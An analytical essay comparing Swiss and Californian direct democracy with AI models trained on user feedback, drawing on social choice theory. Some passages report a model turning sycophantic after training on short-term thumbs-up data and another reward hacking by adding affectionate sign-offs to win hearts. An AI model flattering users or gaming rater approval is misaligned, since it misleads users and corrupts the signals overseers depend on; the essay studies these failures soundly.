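# What frequent public votes suggest about AI systems steered by continuous public feedback

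## How frequent votes work, and how AI systems learn from their users

In most democracies, citizens elect representatives every few years and leave policy decisions to them. A few places are frequent-vote regimes, where citizens often decide policy questions or remove officials by vote, and not only at regular elections. Switzerland holds three or four national votes a year, according to the *Vote and election calendar* on ch.ch, the Swiss authorities' public information site. Californians vote on a batch of proposed laws every second November, and they can remove a governor in mid-term. Critics of frequent-vote regimes expect four problems: decisions that flip back and forth, results decided by a motivated few, decisions that are inconsistent with one another, and too much power for whoever writes the question.

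Some AI systems have come to depend on something similar. Chatbots and coding assistants run on language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. The companies behind them record how users react to the output and adjust the model accordingly. These adjustments can come more often than any electorate has ever voted. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which sells an AI coding assistant, can use this feedback to release a new version of its model every five hours.

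The comparison between voters and AI models is an analogy that draws on separate literatures. Political scientists study referendums, mathematicians study voting rules, and engineers describe how they train models. Recent work has begun to connect the mathematics with the engineering. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that treats training on conflicting human judgments as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes an AI system in which a jury of simulated raters chooses the answers by vote, with new jurors joining as society's values change. Both papers borrow the mathematics of voting. Whether findings about the behaviour of real electorates also apply to AI systems is a separate question,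 and the answer depends on details of procedure.

### Referendums, initiatives and recalls

A referendum is a popular vote on a law or constitutional change that a legislature has already passed or proposed. In Switzerland, every amendment to the federal constitution automatically goes to a vote, called a mandatory referendum. Ordinary federal acts face only an optional referendum, which is held if 50,000 voters or eight cantons (the federation's member states) request it within 100 days of the act's publication, under Article 141 of the constitution, reproduced in International IDEA's *Requirements for a referendum to pass*.

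An act passes a referendum if yes votes outnumber no votes. A constitutional amendment needs a majority of both voters and cantons. Each canton counts as a yes or a no according to the vote within it, and six former half-cantons count for half each, as ch.ch explains. An amendment can therefore win a majority of voters nationwide and still fail. Switzerland requires no minimum turnout for a result to be valid.

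An initiative is a proposal that citizens put to a popular vote by gathering enough signatures. At the federal level, it can only amend the constitution. According to ch.ch, a committee of seven to 27 citizens writes the text and then has 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures. Parliament may declare the initiative invalid if it breaches binding international law or mixes unrelated matters. The vote may be years away, because the Federal Council (the Swiss government) and Parliament deliberate on the proposal first. Parliament can also answer with a counter-proposal. A direct counter-proposal is a rival amendment on the same ballot. Voters say whether they prefer each of the two to the existing law, and in a further question they choose which should take effect if both pass. An indirect counter-proposal is an ordinary law, which can come into force only if the committee withdraws the initiative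 or voters reject it.

Swiss voters go to the polls often, but each question can take years to reach them. They voted on 330 occasions between 1848 and spring 2026, according to the Swiss government's *Popular votes* page, yet a committee that starts collecting signatures today may wait several years for its answer. Even with the ban on mixing unrelated matters, a single yes-or-no vote can cover a lot. On 14 June 2026 the Swiss voted on an initiative to keep the resident population below 10 million until 2050. The Swiss government's *Popular initiative* page explains that exceeding that limit would oblige the country to end its free-movement agreement with the European Union, and that a set of other agreements would lapse along with it.

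California's initiative reaches further because it can create ordinary statutes as well as constitutional amendments. For 2026, the California Secretary of State (2026) required 546,651 valid signatures for a statute and 874,641 for an amendment, or 2.5% and 4.0% of registered voters according to Ballotpedia's *Signature requirements for ballot measures in California*. Initiatives can appear only at general elections, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide*, so voters decide many at once. The November 2026 ballot had nine, along with five measures from the Legislature. Under the state constitution, reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*, the Attorney General writes the title and summary of each petition. If two measures pass at the same election and conflict, the one with more yes votes prevails. The Legislature cannot amend or repeal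 an initiative statute without voter approval, unless the initiative itself allows it.

Californians can also challenge a law that the Legislature has just passed. Opponents have 90 days and need the same 546,651 signatures. Under the California Secretary of State's rules, the law loses its force once the raw count of signatures reaches that number, before officials have verified them. If the petition is valid, the law stays suspended until the voters decide, so 2.5% of registered voters can suspend an act of the Legislature until the vote. The ballot then asks whether to "Keep the law" or "Overturn the law".

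A recall is a vote, started by petition, on removing an elected official before the term ends. A California petition must give a reason, but nobody may review whether the reason is good enough. Under the state constitution, as published by Justia, petitioners have 160 days to gather signatures equal to 12% of the last vote for the office if the official serves the whole state, or 20% for a legislator. Eleven recall efforts against state officials have reached the ballot since 1913, and six removed the official, including one governor, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 5 Changes Recall Election Process for Statewide Officers*. Voters used to choose the replacement on the same ballot, until they passed Proposition 5, which removes that question. With 91% of the vote counted, about 52% of voters had backed the measure, according to Wolffe (2026), *California voters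 overhaul recall elections, pass Democratic-backed Prop. 5*.

### From a heart emoji to a new model

The AI counterpart of a ballot is the user signal, which is anything a user does that the company records as approval or disapproval. Examples include a thumbs-up, an emoji, an accepted edit and a chat the user chose to continue. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used one such signal to change a model.

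Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a response to attach a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. Meta chose the heart over the thumbs-up as its feedback signal partly because it better predicted whether users would come back. Han and colleagues report that a rise of ten percentage points in a new user's first-day rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for the same rise in thumbs-ups.

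The next step is to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict approval. Developers then use its scores to train the first model or to select among its outputs. Meta's engineers gathered a million responses and labelled each one 1 if it had drawn a heart and 0 if it had not, oversampling responses with hearts until they made up 10% of the data. Giving no reaction therefore counted the same as disapproving, whereas people who don't vote in a Swiss referendum count for neither side. Once trained, the reward model can score any response, including the vast majority that nobody reacted to and those that no user has seen.

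Reward models more commonly learn from comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a score r and sets

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even split among raters, and a gap of 1 means about 73% prefer the higher-scoring response. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

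Then comes optimisation, by a method called reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Meta's engineers drew four responses at a time and trained on the one they selected by score. They used three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, with weights of 0.7, 0.3 and, depending on the run, 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They also penalised the model for drifting too far from where it started. In the standard formulation, which Halpern and colleagues give, training maximises

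average reward − (1/β) × distance from the original model

and the setting β governs how much a small lead is worth. Suppose that raters prefer A to B by 55% to 45%, and that the original model produced the two equally often. With β at 1 the trained model would, in the ideal case, answer A 55% of the time. With β at 10 it would answer A about 88% of the time. A referendum would turn the same 55% into complete victory for A, so a model under strong optimisation behaves more like a majority vote than like an opinion poll.

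Testing and release come last. Meta gave randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the model, with at least a million prompts to each version, and counted hearts. The version with a lighter weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and the version with a heavier weight received 28% more, but the heavier weight also lowered helpfulness scores more. A company that likes such a result releases the new version, users react to it, and the loop starts again.

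### Four routes for public input

Ratings can enter this loop during training and when a developer decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals it trained the model on, so users' ratings helped shape the model. Before release, the company also gave the finished model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. In a live test like this, users help decide whether a version is released but don't change the version itself.

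The public can also influence a model from outside the training process. Users can campaign through petitions, angry posts or cancelled subscriptions, and the company's managers decide whether to give in. Alternatively, a company or research group can put questions to a survey or citizen panel and use the answers to write rules for the model. Halpern and colleagues note that a written "constitution" for a model is itself the product of aggregated preferences, so the problems of voting arise again when the rules are written.

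| Procedure | Who takes part | What they decide | Who sets the question | How often | How a decision comes undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss federal votes | Eligible voters, no minimum turnout | Constitutional amendments; acts that 50,000 voters or eight cantons challenge | Parliament or an initiative committee | Three or four times a year | For the constitution, only by another vote |
| California ballot measures | Registered voters | Statutes, amendments, newly passed laws | The Legislature or petitioners; the Attorney General writes petition titles | Initiatives every second November | For an initiative statute, by another vote, unless its text lets the Legislature act alone |
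| California recalls | Voters of the state or district | Whether one official stays | Petitioners | Whenever a petition succeeds | The official may run in a special election for the office |
| Ratings used in training | Users whose reactions the company records | The score of a single response | The company, by choosing signals and weights | Continuously | Retraining, or return to an earlier version |
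| Live tests | A sample of users | Which version looks better | The company | Before a release | Rollback, which took OpenAI about a day in 2025 |
| Public campaigns | Anyone who joins | Nothing directly; the company may give way | The organisers | Irregularly | The company changes course again |
| Surveys and panels | People whom the organisers recruit | Advice on the model's rules | The organisers | Occasionally | The company rewrites the rules |

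A yes vote in Switzerland or California changes the law. A million thumbs-up change nothing until a company decides to use them.

### What the comparison predicts

If user signals resemble frequent votes in the relevant ways, the four problems the critics describe should appear in both, and each is specific enough to test.

Volatility means reversing earlier decisions more often than changes in what people want or know would explain. If frequent voting causes it, places that vote more often should reverse more of their decisions, even when surveys show that opinion is stable. Likewise, a model updated daily should switch back and forth between behaviours more than one updated twice a year, given the same users with the same tastes. Change alone is not evidence of volatility, because a system should change when people really change their minds.

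Low-turnout capture happens when a small, motivated group decides the result because most eligible people did not take part. Low turnout alone proves little, because the few who vote may want the same thing as the rest. Testing for capture requires comparing the actual result with what everybody would have chosen. For an AI system, this means comparing a reward model trained on volunteers' reactions with one trained on a random sample of users. Meta's 0.1% is low, but it is a share of messages, not people, so the hearts could have come from a handful of enthusiasts or from millions of users who each gave one.

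An incoherent bundle is a set of decisions that each have majority support, but that cannot all be carried out together or that no majority wants as a set. Such bundles should be rare when people have separable preferences, meaning that their view on one question does not depend on the outcome of the others. They should be more common when the questions are linked, as taxes and spending are. An AI model would have the same problem if each of its responses pleased most raters but its conduct as a whole pleased few of them.

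The agenda-setter is whoever decides which question goes to the vote, in what words, when, and against what alternative. Experiments are the best way to test the prediction that these choices affect the result. Researchers can keep the voters fixed and change the wording or the reversion outcome (what happens if the proposal fails, usually the status quo). A company could run a similar test with its own users by training one model on heart reactions and another on thumbs-up reactions, and comparing the two.

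### Where voters and raters differ

Several differences could break the comparison, and they do not all push the same way.

Unlike voters, who judge policies, raters judge single responses. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to one flattering answer might well vote against a flattering assistant. OpenAI's update of April 2025 made its model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users even when this was inaccurate or against their interests. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A reward model has to get from single ratings to general conduct, which requires three kinds of generalization that counting ballots does not. Halpern and colleagues list them: from rated responses to unrated ones, from the prompts in the data to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to the wider population.

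Raters often do not know that they are voting. A heart is at least a deliberate gesture, although Han and colleagues observe that people often use it to close a conversation on a warm note. Cursor also tracks whether code that its model wrote stays in the user's project, and probably few people who keep a piece of code think of it as a vote. People who do not know they are voting do not deliberate, but they also do not organise or vote tactically, which ought to make capture harder. A few raters evidently do know what they are doing, since Han and colleagues call some user feedback adversarial.

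The most serious difference is that an AI system can learn to influence its raters. Politicians also court voters, but a ballot question's wording stays fixed during the vote, while training shifts a model's answers towards whatever raters reward. When Meta's engineers optimised too hard for hearts, the model began ending answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which collected hearts without improving the answers. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward through behaviour that does not serve the reward's purpose. A model's wide range of possible outputs makes this easier. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Dai and Fleisig with the observation that elections have distinct candidates, whereas a model has a vast number of possible outputs and itself changes as the data come in. On this point, the voting record probably makes AI systems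 look safer than they are.

AI companies, however, can correct mistakes faster than voters can. They can test an update before release and withdraw it within days. OpenAI finished rolling out its sycophantic model on a Friday, began a full rollback on the Monday and needed about 24 hours to complete it. Californians who regret an initiative statute must usually wait for another statewide election. Volatility should do less harm when changes are this easy to reverse, although easy reversal may also encourage more volatility. Testing is a weak safeguard when it relies on the same kind of feedback as the update. Users in OpenAI's live test liked the new model, but the test was in effect a second popular vote, with similar voters and much the same question. The people who felt that something was off were expert testers, and OpenAI overruled them.

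## What theory says about deciding many questions by separate majorities

Frequent votes can produce bad results even when everybody takes part and knows exactly what they want, because of how majorities on separate questions combine. Examples with three or five voters are enough to show this.

### Three majorities and an impossible budget

Suppose a government's budget is currently balanced, and three voters decide whether to cut taxes, maintain current spending, and keep the budget balanced. The government can do any two of these, but not all three.

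| | Cut taxes | Keep spending | Balance the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |

Every voter has chosen a workable plan. The winning set, YYY, is unworkable, and nobody voted for it.

Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, studied how separate votes on several measures can produce a combination of results that few or no voters chose. In one of their examples, 11 voters face four measures. Eight voters each want to pass three measures and reject one, and two of these eight oppose each measure. The other three voters want to reject all four. Every measure therefore passes by 6 to 5, even though no voter wanted to pass all four and the most common ballot rejected them all.

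Separate majorities can also produce a set of winning results that can't all be carried out, but only if the questions are logically linked. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem as the "discursive dilemma", in which people who each hold consistent views reach majority judgments that contradict one another. Bond measures for two unrelated projects can't contradict each other this way, however people vote.

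Both faults can occur only with three or more questions. If everyone answers two questions, the two majorities must share at least one voter, so someone always voted for the winning pair of answers.

How much the paradox matters depends on what voters think of the result. Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million ballots that voters in Los Angeles County cast on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. No ballot matched the county's majority on all 28, which is unsurprising because 28 yes-or-no questions allow 268 million combinations. Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot are more informative. County majorities approved two and rejected one, a combination that fewer than 6% of voters chose, while 26% voted for all three and 25% against all three. Even this may have been a tolerable compromise, because ballots record only first choices, and an outcome that nobody ranks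 first could still be everybody's second choice.

### When one answer depends on another

A voter who wants to cut taxes only if spending also falls cannot say so on a yes-or-no ballot. Such preferences are called non-separable. The textbook chapter *Trouble in Direct Democracy* illustrates them with a college short of parking spaces, where students vote on doubling the price of a permit and on building a garage.

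| Ranking | Dave | Mike | Pete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Higher price only | Garage only | Neither |
| Second | Garage only | Both | Garage only |
| Third | Both | Higher price only | Higher price only |
| Worst | Neither | Neither | Both |

If each votes for his favourite outcome, both proposals fail by 2 to 1. The college does nothing, which is the worst outcome for Dave and Mike. A larger electorate would not help. If it had equal numbers of voters like Dave and voters like Mike, a single voter like Pete would be enough to produce the outcome that everybody else ranks last.

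Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that when some voters have non-separable preferences, separate majorities can miss a Condorcet winner, an outcome that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. Separate majorities can even select a Condorcet loser, which would lose to every other outcome. Non-separable preferences are probably common. Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats (2011), in *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections*, modelled voters who care about the total cost of everything that passes, and found that their preferences were non-separable in all but extreme cases.

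Voting on one question at a time can help. If the college votes on the permit price first and announces that it has failed, Dave will support the garage. The garage then passes, and both Dave and Mike are better off. Lacy and Niou find that sequential voting and vote trading both rule out Condorcet losers, and argue that both are easier for legislatures than for referendum voters. But Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) show that when voters act strategically, reordering the questions cannot completely prevent these paradoxes.

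Frequent votes may be better than rare ones in this respect. Swiss voters can see what passed in March before they vote in June, whereas Californians have to answer a batch of questions at once.

### What separable preferences do and do not fix

The usual reply to these examples is that many ballot questions have little to do with one another. According to *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, if every voter has separable preferences, separate majorities will select the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. No voter can then guarantee a better result by voting insincerely. Both results can fail if even one voter's preferences are not separable.

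Even then, everybody can dislike the result. In *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003) consider three voters who cast the ballots YYN, YNY and NYY, as in the budget example, but on proposals with no logical link between them. All three proposals pass, yet every voter may prefer to reject all three. This happens if, for instance, each proposal is a local project that gives two voters a small benefit and does the third great harm.

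| | Project A | Project B | Project C | All three | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The voters' preferences are separable, because what a project is worth to a voter does not depend on which other projects pass. Every project passes by 2 to 1, and every voter ends up worse off than if none had passed.

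Özkal-Sanver and Sanver prove that no method that treats voters alike and applies the same rule to each proposal separately can guarantee to prevent this when there are three or more proposals or an even number of voters. The problem disappears if voters give every proposal equal weight. Separable preferences therefore remove the problems caused by conditional wishes, but not those caused by differences in how strongly people feel about each proposal.

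One remedy is to let voters express that strength. Casella and Gelman (2008) studied "storable votes", which people can save on one question and use on another. In theory and in experiments, people cast more votes on questions they care more about, and voters are typically better off overall. In the example above, each voter could cast three votes against the project that is costly to them, and all the projects would then fail, as everybody would prefer.

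### How most voters can lose most of the time

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe found another problem, which arises even when voters care equally about every question. Suppose five voters cast the ballots YNN, NYN, NNY, YYY and YYY on three questions. Yes wins each question by 3 to 2. The last two voters get everything they want, but the first three, a majority of the electorate, each lose on two questions.

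*The Price of Majority Support* (2022) defines Anscombe's paradox as a case in which more than half the voters disagree with the majority on more than half the topics. If the three frustrated voters care equally about every question, they would all vote to repeal the whole package. An electorate could therefore adopt three measures in separate votes and then repeal them in a single vote, without anybody changing their mind. This is volatility in the strict sense, caused by grouping the questions differently.

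The mathematician Carl Wagner found a condition that rules the paradox out, which *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) calls the "Rule of 3/4". If the winning side averages at least 75% of the vote across all questions, Anscombe's paradox cannot occur. The proof is short. The average winning share is also the share of all individual votes that end up on the winning side. Suppose that more than half the voters were on the winning side less than half the time. Even if everybody else won every time, the total would be below

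½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾

so an average of three-quarters or more is incompatible with the paradox. In the five-voter example the average is only 60%.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and most sets of close votes will not produce the paradox. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* cites a proof by Laffond and Lainé that the paradox also cannot occur if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41% of the questions. The example does not meet this condition, because the first two voters disagree on two of the three questions. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) extends Wagner's rule to votes with weights, such as those that reflect how much voters care about each topic. The weighted average must again reach three-quarters.

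### The same losers every time

Over many votes, it also matters whether the same people keep losing. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) gives the example of friends who go out together every week and choose where by majority vote. If there are five friends, and three always want pizza while two always want sushi, the group will eat pizza every week and the two who want sushi will never get their way.

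Majority rule creates a permanent minority only when voting blocs are stable, so that people who disagree on one question tend to disagree on the next. If every vote splits 60 to 40 and each person's chance of being in the minority is independent of earlier votes, a given person has only about a one in 10,000 chance of losing ten times in a row.

In 2020, Martin Lackner proposed "perpetual voting", in which past results affect the next decision, as a way to deal with such blocs. Under one such rule, a person who has already won w times counts for 1/(1 + 2w) of a vote. Pizza wins the first week by 3 to 2. The three pizza lovers then count for a third of a vote each, so sushi wins the second week by 2 to 1. Over ten weeks, the group eats pizza six times and sushi four times, in proportion to the size of each bloc.

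*Perpetual Voting* (2021) examines rules of this kind and finds that few give proportional results, even when preferences never change. Another test is the longest "dry spell", or run of consecutive decisions that go against the same person. The paper shows that some simple weighting methods can limit dry spells while ensuring that unanimous decisions do not affect later ones.

A national electorate could hardly use such a rule, because officials would need to know how each person had voted, which a secret ballot prevents. A company that records users' reactions by account could apply it more easily. In either case, missing votes are a problem because there is no record of what absent people wanted. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes using artificial delegates to address this.

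### Cycles and the power to choose the order

Voting on the three local projects can also produce a cycle. If there are no projects at first and each is put to a vote in turn, voters 1 and 2 approve A, voters 1 and 3 then add B, and voters 2 and 3 add C. Everybody is now worse off than at the start, so all three vote to scrap all the projects, and the process can begin again.

Majority preferences can go round in a circle, which is called a Condorcet cycle after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who discovered it. The simplest case has three voters who rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the group first chooses between A and B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B and C, A wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes determines the result.

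Real legislatures may have faced such cycles. In August 1846 the US House of Representatives considered funding a territorial settlement with Mexico, and the Wilmot Proviso, which would ban slavery in any land acquired. The political scientist William Riker reconstructed the members' preferences. By Brams and colleagues' count, the House would have preferred the money with the ban to the money alone by 93 to 79, the money alone to doing nothing by about 130 to 43, and doing nothing to the money with the ban by 107 to 65. These totals depend on Riker's reading of what members wanted, since the House did not hold all three votes in that form.

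Brams and colleagues also show that a cycle is a special case of the multiple-elections paradox. The three comparisons can be put as yes-or-no questions about whether A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. In a cycle, the majority gives the same answer to all three, which no voter with a consistent ranking would do. Cycles can arise among people who rate AI responses as well as among legislators.

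Cycles cannot occur if the options lie along one dimension, such as the size of a budget, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their ideal. The ideal of the median voter, the voter in the middle, then beats every alternative. With two or more dimensions, cycles are almost always possible. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that whoever controls the order of proposals can then lead voters from almost any policy to almost any other, with a majority approving every step.

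Suppose three villages, A, B and C, lie 10 kilometres apart at the corners of a triangle. They are voting on where to put a shared clinic, and each wants it as close as possible. The initial plan puts it at the centre of the triangle. The agenda-setter picks two villages and draws a straight line through them. The site's mirror image across that line is exactly as far from each of the two villages as the original site. The agenda-setter proposes a spot a few metres short of the mirror image, which is slightly closer to both villages, so they vote yes.

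| Stage | Villages in favour | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 5.8 km | 5.8 km | 5.8 km |
| First vote | A and B | 5.8 km | 5.8 km | 11.5 km |
| Second vote | B and C | 15.3 km | 5.8 km | 11.5 km |
| Third vote | A and C | 15.3 km | 20.8 km | 11.5 km |
| Fourth vote | A and B | 15.3 km | 20.8 km | 25.2 km |

After four votes the clinic is about 20 kilometres from the centre, and every village prefers the original site. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result to much more general preferences and confirmed that an agenda can lead to outcomes that everybody likes less than an available alternative.

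### Why actual votes are more stable than this

McKelvey's result depends on strong assumptions. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists them. The agenda-setter must know everybody's preferences. Voters must act on tiny differences and judge each proposal without considering what might follow it. Existing policy must enter the voting at the start, and there can be no limit on the number of proposals or on how far apart they are. The paper also shows that the scope for manipulation depends on how voters' preferred policies are distributed. If the lines that divide the electorate in half all pass close to one another, moving policy away from the centre takes a long and erratic series of votes, but moving it towards the centre is easy.

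When a company tests each new version of an AI system against the current one, its users are much like McKelvey's voters. They compare two versions without knowing what the next will be. But the company would need to know their preferences in great detail to lead them to a version they would not choose.

Institutions can also prevent cycles. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considers voting on one dimension at a time. The villages could vote first on how far east the clinic should be and then on how far north. Each vote has a median, so each has a stable result. If A lies due west of B, the clinic ends up halfway between them. But if the villages measured along the line from B to C instead, it would end up halfway between those two. The procedure therefore gives power to whoever defines the dimensions. It also relies on separate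 votes, which produce incoherent bundles when questions are linked.

The economist Gordon Tullock argued that vote trading explains why legislatures are stable even though voting cycles are easy to construct. Members who care most about different things can agree on a package and keep to it. Millions of referendum voters have no practical way to make such a bargain.

Voters who think ahead are another safeguard if the agenda-setter has to announce the whole sequence of proposals in advance, because they can reject a proposal that leads to an outcome they dislike. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that this protection can vanish if the agenda-setter can choose each proposal after seeing the last result.

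In an example from Ali and colleagues, the existing policy is Z, and the agenda-setter likes W best, then X, then Y. Majorities prefer Y to Z, X to Y, and W to X. There are three rounds of voting, and the agenda-setter begins by proposing Y. Voters can work out that if they accept, the next two rounds will take them to X and then W. If they refuse, the remaining two rounds will take them to Y and then X. A majority prefers W to X, so Y passes and the agenda-setter eventually gets W, even though all three voters in the example would rather have kept Z.

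This result also requires that, at every policy other than the agenda-setter's favourite, both the agenda-setter and a majority prefer some available alternative. When policies are points in space, this almost always holds with three or more dimensions, but typically not with fewer. There must also be a last round. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the agenda-setter has much less power when voters can reconsider a decision indefinitely. Frequent votes may therefore give citizens some protection against the agenda-setter, as long as no vote is final.

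### Take it or leave it

An agenda-setter can have power even in a single vote, without a cycle. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyse one vote on a public budget. An official, such as a school superintendent who wants to spend as much as possible, proposes a budget. Voters either accept it or get the reversion outcome, which is set by law.

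Suppose the median voter's ideal budget is 5, the reversion outcome is 2 and the official wants 10. Assume also that voters always prefer whichever option is closer to their ideal. In a choice between 2 and some higher proposal p, everybody whose ideal lies above the midpoint, (p + 2)/2, will vote yes. The proposal passes if that midpoint is below the median voter's ideal:

(p + 2)/2 < 5, so p < 8

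The official can therefore obtain almost 8, even though a majority would prefer 5. If the reversion outcome is 4, the official can obtain almost 6. In general, if the median ideal is m and the reversion outcome r is below it, the limit is 2m − r. As in the clinic example, this limit is as far above the median as r is below it. When the reversion outcome is 5 or more, no increase can pass.

The worse the outcome if voters reject a proposal, the larger the budget an official can get them to approve. If rejection means closing the schools, voters will accept a much larger budget to keep them open. Romer and Rosenthal point out that requiring voters to approve all spending may therefore lead to a larger budget than letting officials spend a certain amount without a vote.

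Without symmetrical preferences, the exact figures could change, but the direction of the effect would not. Romer and Rosenthal assume that preferences have a single peak, that everybody votes, that the official knows what voters want, and that there is only one vote and one proposal. Unlike McKelvey's theorem, their model has a single dimension, where no cycle would arise.

### The test on Oregon's school budgets

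Oregon was a good place to test the model. School districts there needed voters' approval for any budget above a statutory limit. In simplified form, this limit was a base amount linked to the district's 1916 spending and raised by 6% a year. Decades later, districts that had spent little in 1916 had a very low reversion outcome, often zero. Officials could not change it, and it did not depend on current spending. If voters got the median voter's ideal budget, these historical differences should not have affected budgets.

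Romer and Rosenthal later found that school spending in Oregon was higher in districts where the reversion outcome was lower, as the model predicts. This comparison leaves some room for doubt, because districts that were poor in 1916 may differ from others in ways that also affect school spending today.

A change in the law provided a stronger test. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" allowed districts whose voters rejected a budget to spend at least as much as the year before, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with low spending if they voted no.

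Oregon's districts could also hold a limited number of further votes after a defeat. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, built a statistical model of these repeated votes that allows for the possibility that officials learn about voters from each defeat. Rosenthal and Zame (2022), in *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters*, analyse a case in which voters consider a possible second proposal when they respond to the first. For example, a voter who expects a budget of 6 next month has less reason to accept 8 today.

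Competing proposals weaken the agenda-setter more directly. If a rival can put 6 on the ballot against the official's 8, a majority will choose 6, and further competition will push the result towards 5. A Swiss ballot with a direct counter-proposal provides some of this competition. Leaving aside the separate count by cantons, the answers to its three questions identify the option that beats both others, if there is one. Competition is more expensive in California, where a rival group must first gather more than half a million signatures. Romer and Rosenthal suggested that their model suited Californian initiatives because new alternatives cost so much to produce.

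## The Swiss record: turnout, reversals and consistency over many votes

Swiss voters have decided more national questions than any other electorate. They decided about 2.2 proposals a year between 1874 and 1970 and have decided about 8.5 a year since, according to *Direkte Demokratie in der Schweiz* (Schaub and Bühlmann, 2022), a collection of studies of Swiss voting. If frequent votes alone caused the four problems, Switzerland should have all of them by now.

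### Who turns up

*How representative are referendums?* (Leininger and Heyne, 2017) reports that turnout averaged 40.8% in 148 Swiss national votes between 1981 and 1999. It ranged from about 30% to 80%, and in 112 of the votes it was lower than at the previous parliamentary election. Turnout in the June 2026 vote on a population cap was 58.9%, according to Swissinfo's *Why voter turnout is so low in Switzerland*, compared with 46.7% at the 2023 parliamentary election.

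On a typical voting Sunday, most eligible citizens do not vote, but they are not the same citizens each time. The city of St Gallen records who has voted, though not how. Dermont and Stadelmann-Steffen (2014), in *Die politische Partizipation der jungen Erwachsenen*, used its register to follow people through 18 elections and voting days between 2010 and 2014. Of those on the register throughout, 82.7% voted at least once, a figure the political scientist Uwe Serdült calls "cumulative turnout", and just over 15% voted every time. Geneva's registers show a similar pattern. Over more than 30 voting days, about 10% of eligible voters never took part, about 10% always did, and the rest voted sometimes. Dermont (2016), in *Taking Turns at the Ballot Box*, likewise found that a majority in one Swiss commune voted in some but not all of 15 ballots.

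Registers of who voted matter because people misreport how often they vote. About 40% of respondents in Swiss surveys say they normally vote ten times out of ten.

High cumulative turnout does not mean equal influence, because it counts a person who voted once in four years the same as a person who missed only one vote. If everybody in St Gallen had an independent 45% chance of voting on each of the 18 days, only about two people in 100,000 would have missed all of them, and fewer than one in a million would have voted every time. In fact, about 17% never voted and about 15% always did, while the remaining two-thirds or so voted on some days and not others. *Voter turnout in direct democracy* (Goldberg and Sciarini, 2021) reported a consistent result from 43 votes in Geneva, where a citizen's past participation was the main influence on whether they voted again.

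Regular voters also differ from everyone else. In St Gallen, the highest turnout among 18- to 25-year-olds was 39.8%, well below the lowest among 66- to 75-year-olds, 56.9%. The legal scholar Léonie Marti told Swissinfo that the real problem is the repeated absence of the same social groups, for structural reasons. Evidence also suggests that selective voters dilute the regular voters' influence when they vote. According to *The Underexplored Species* (Sciarini, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2015), selective voters make up most of the electorate and are politically closer to abstainers than to people who always vote.

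### Whether full turnout would have changed the results

Whether low turnout led to capture depends on what the non-voters wanted. Until 1999, surveys after each Swiss vote asked non-voters how they would have voted, and Leininger and Heyne used the answers to estimate what the whole population wanted. They reweighted the data because turnout in the surveys was on average 16.5 percentage points higher than actual turnout.

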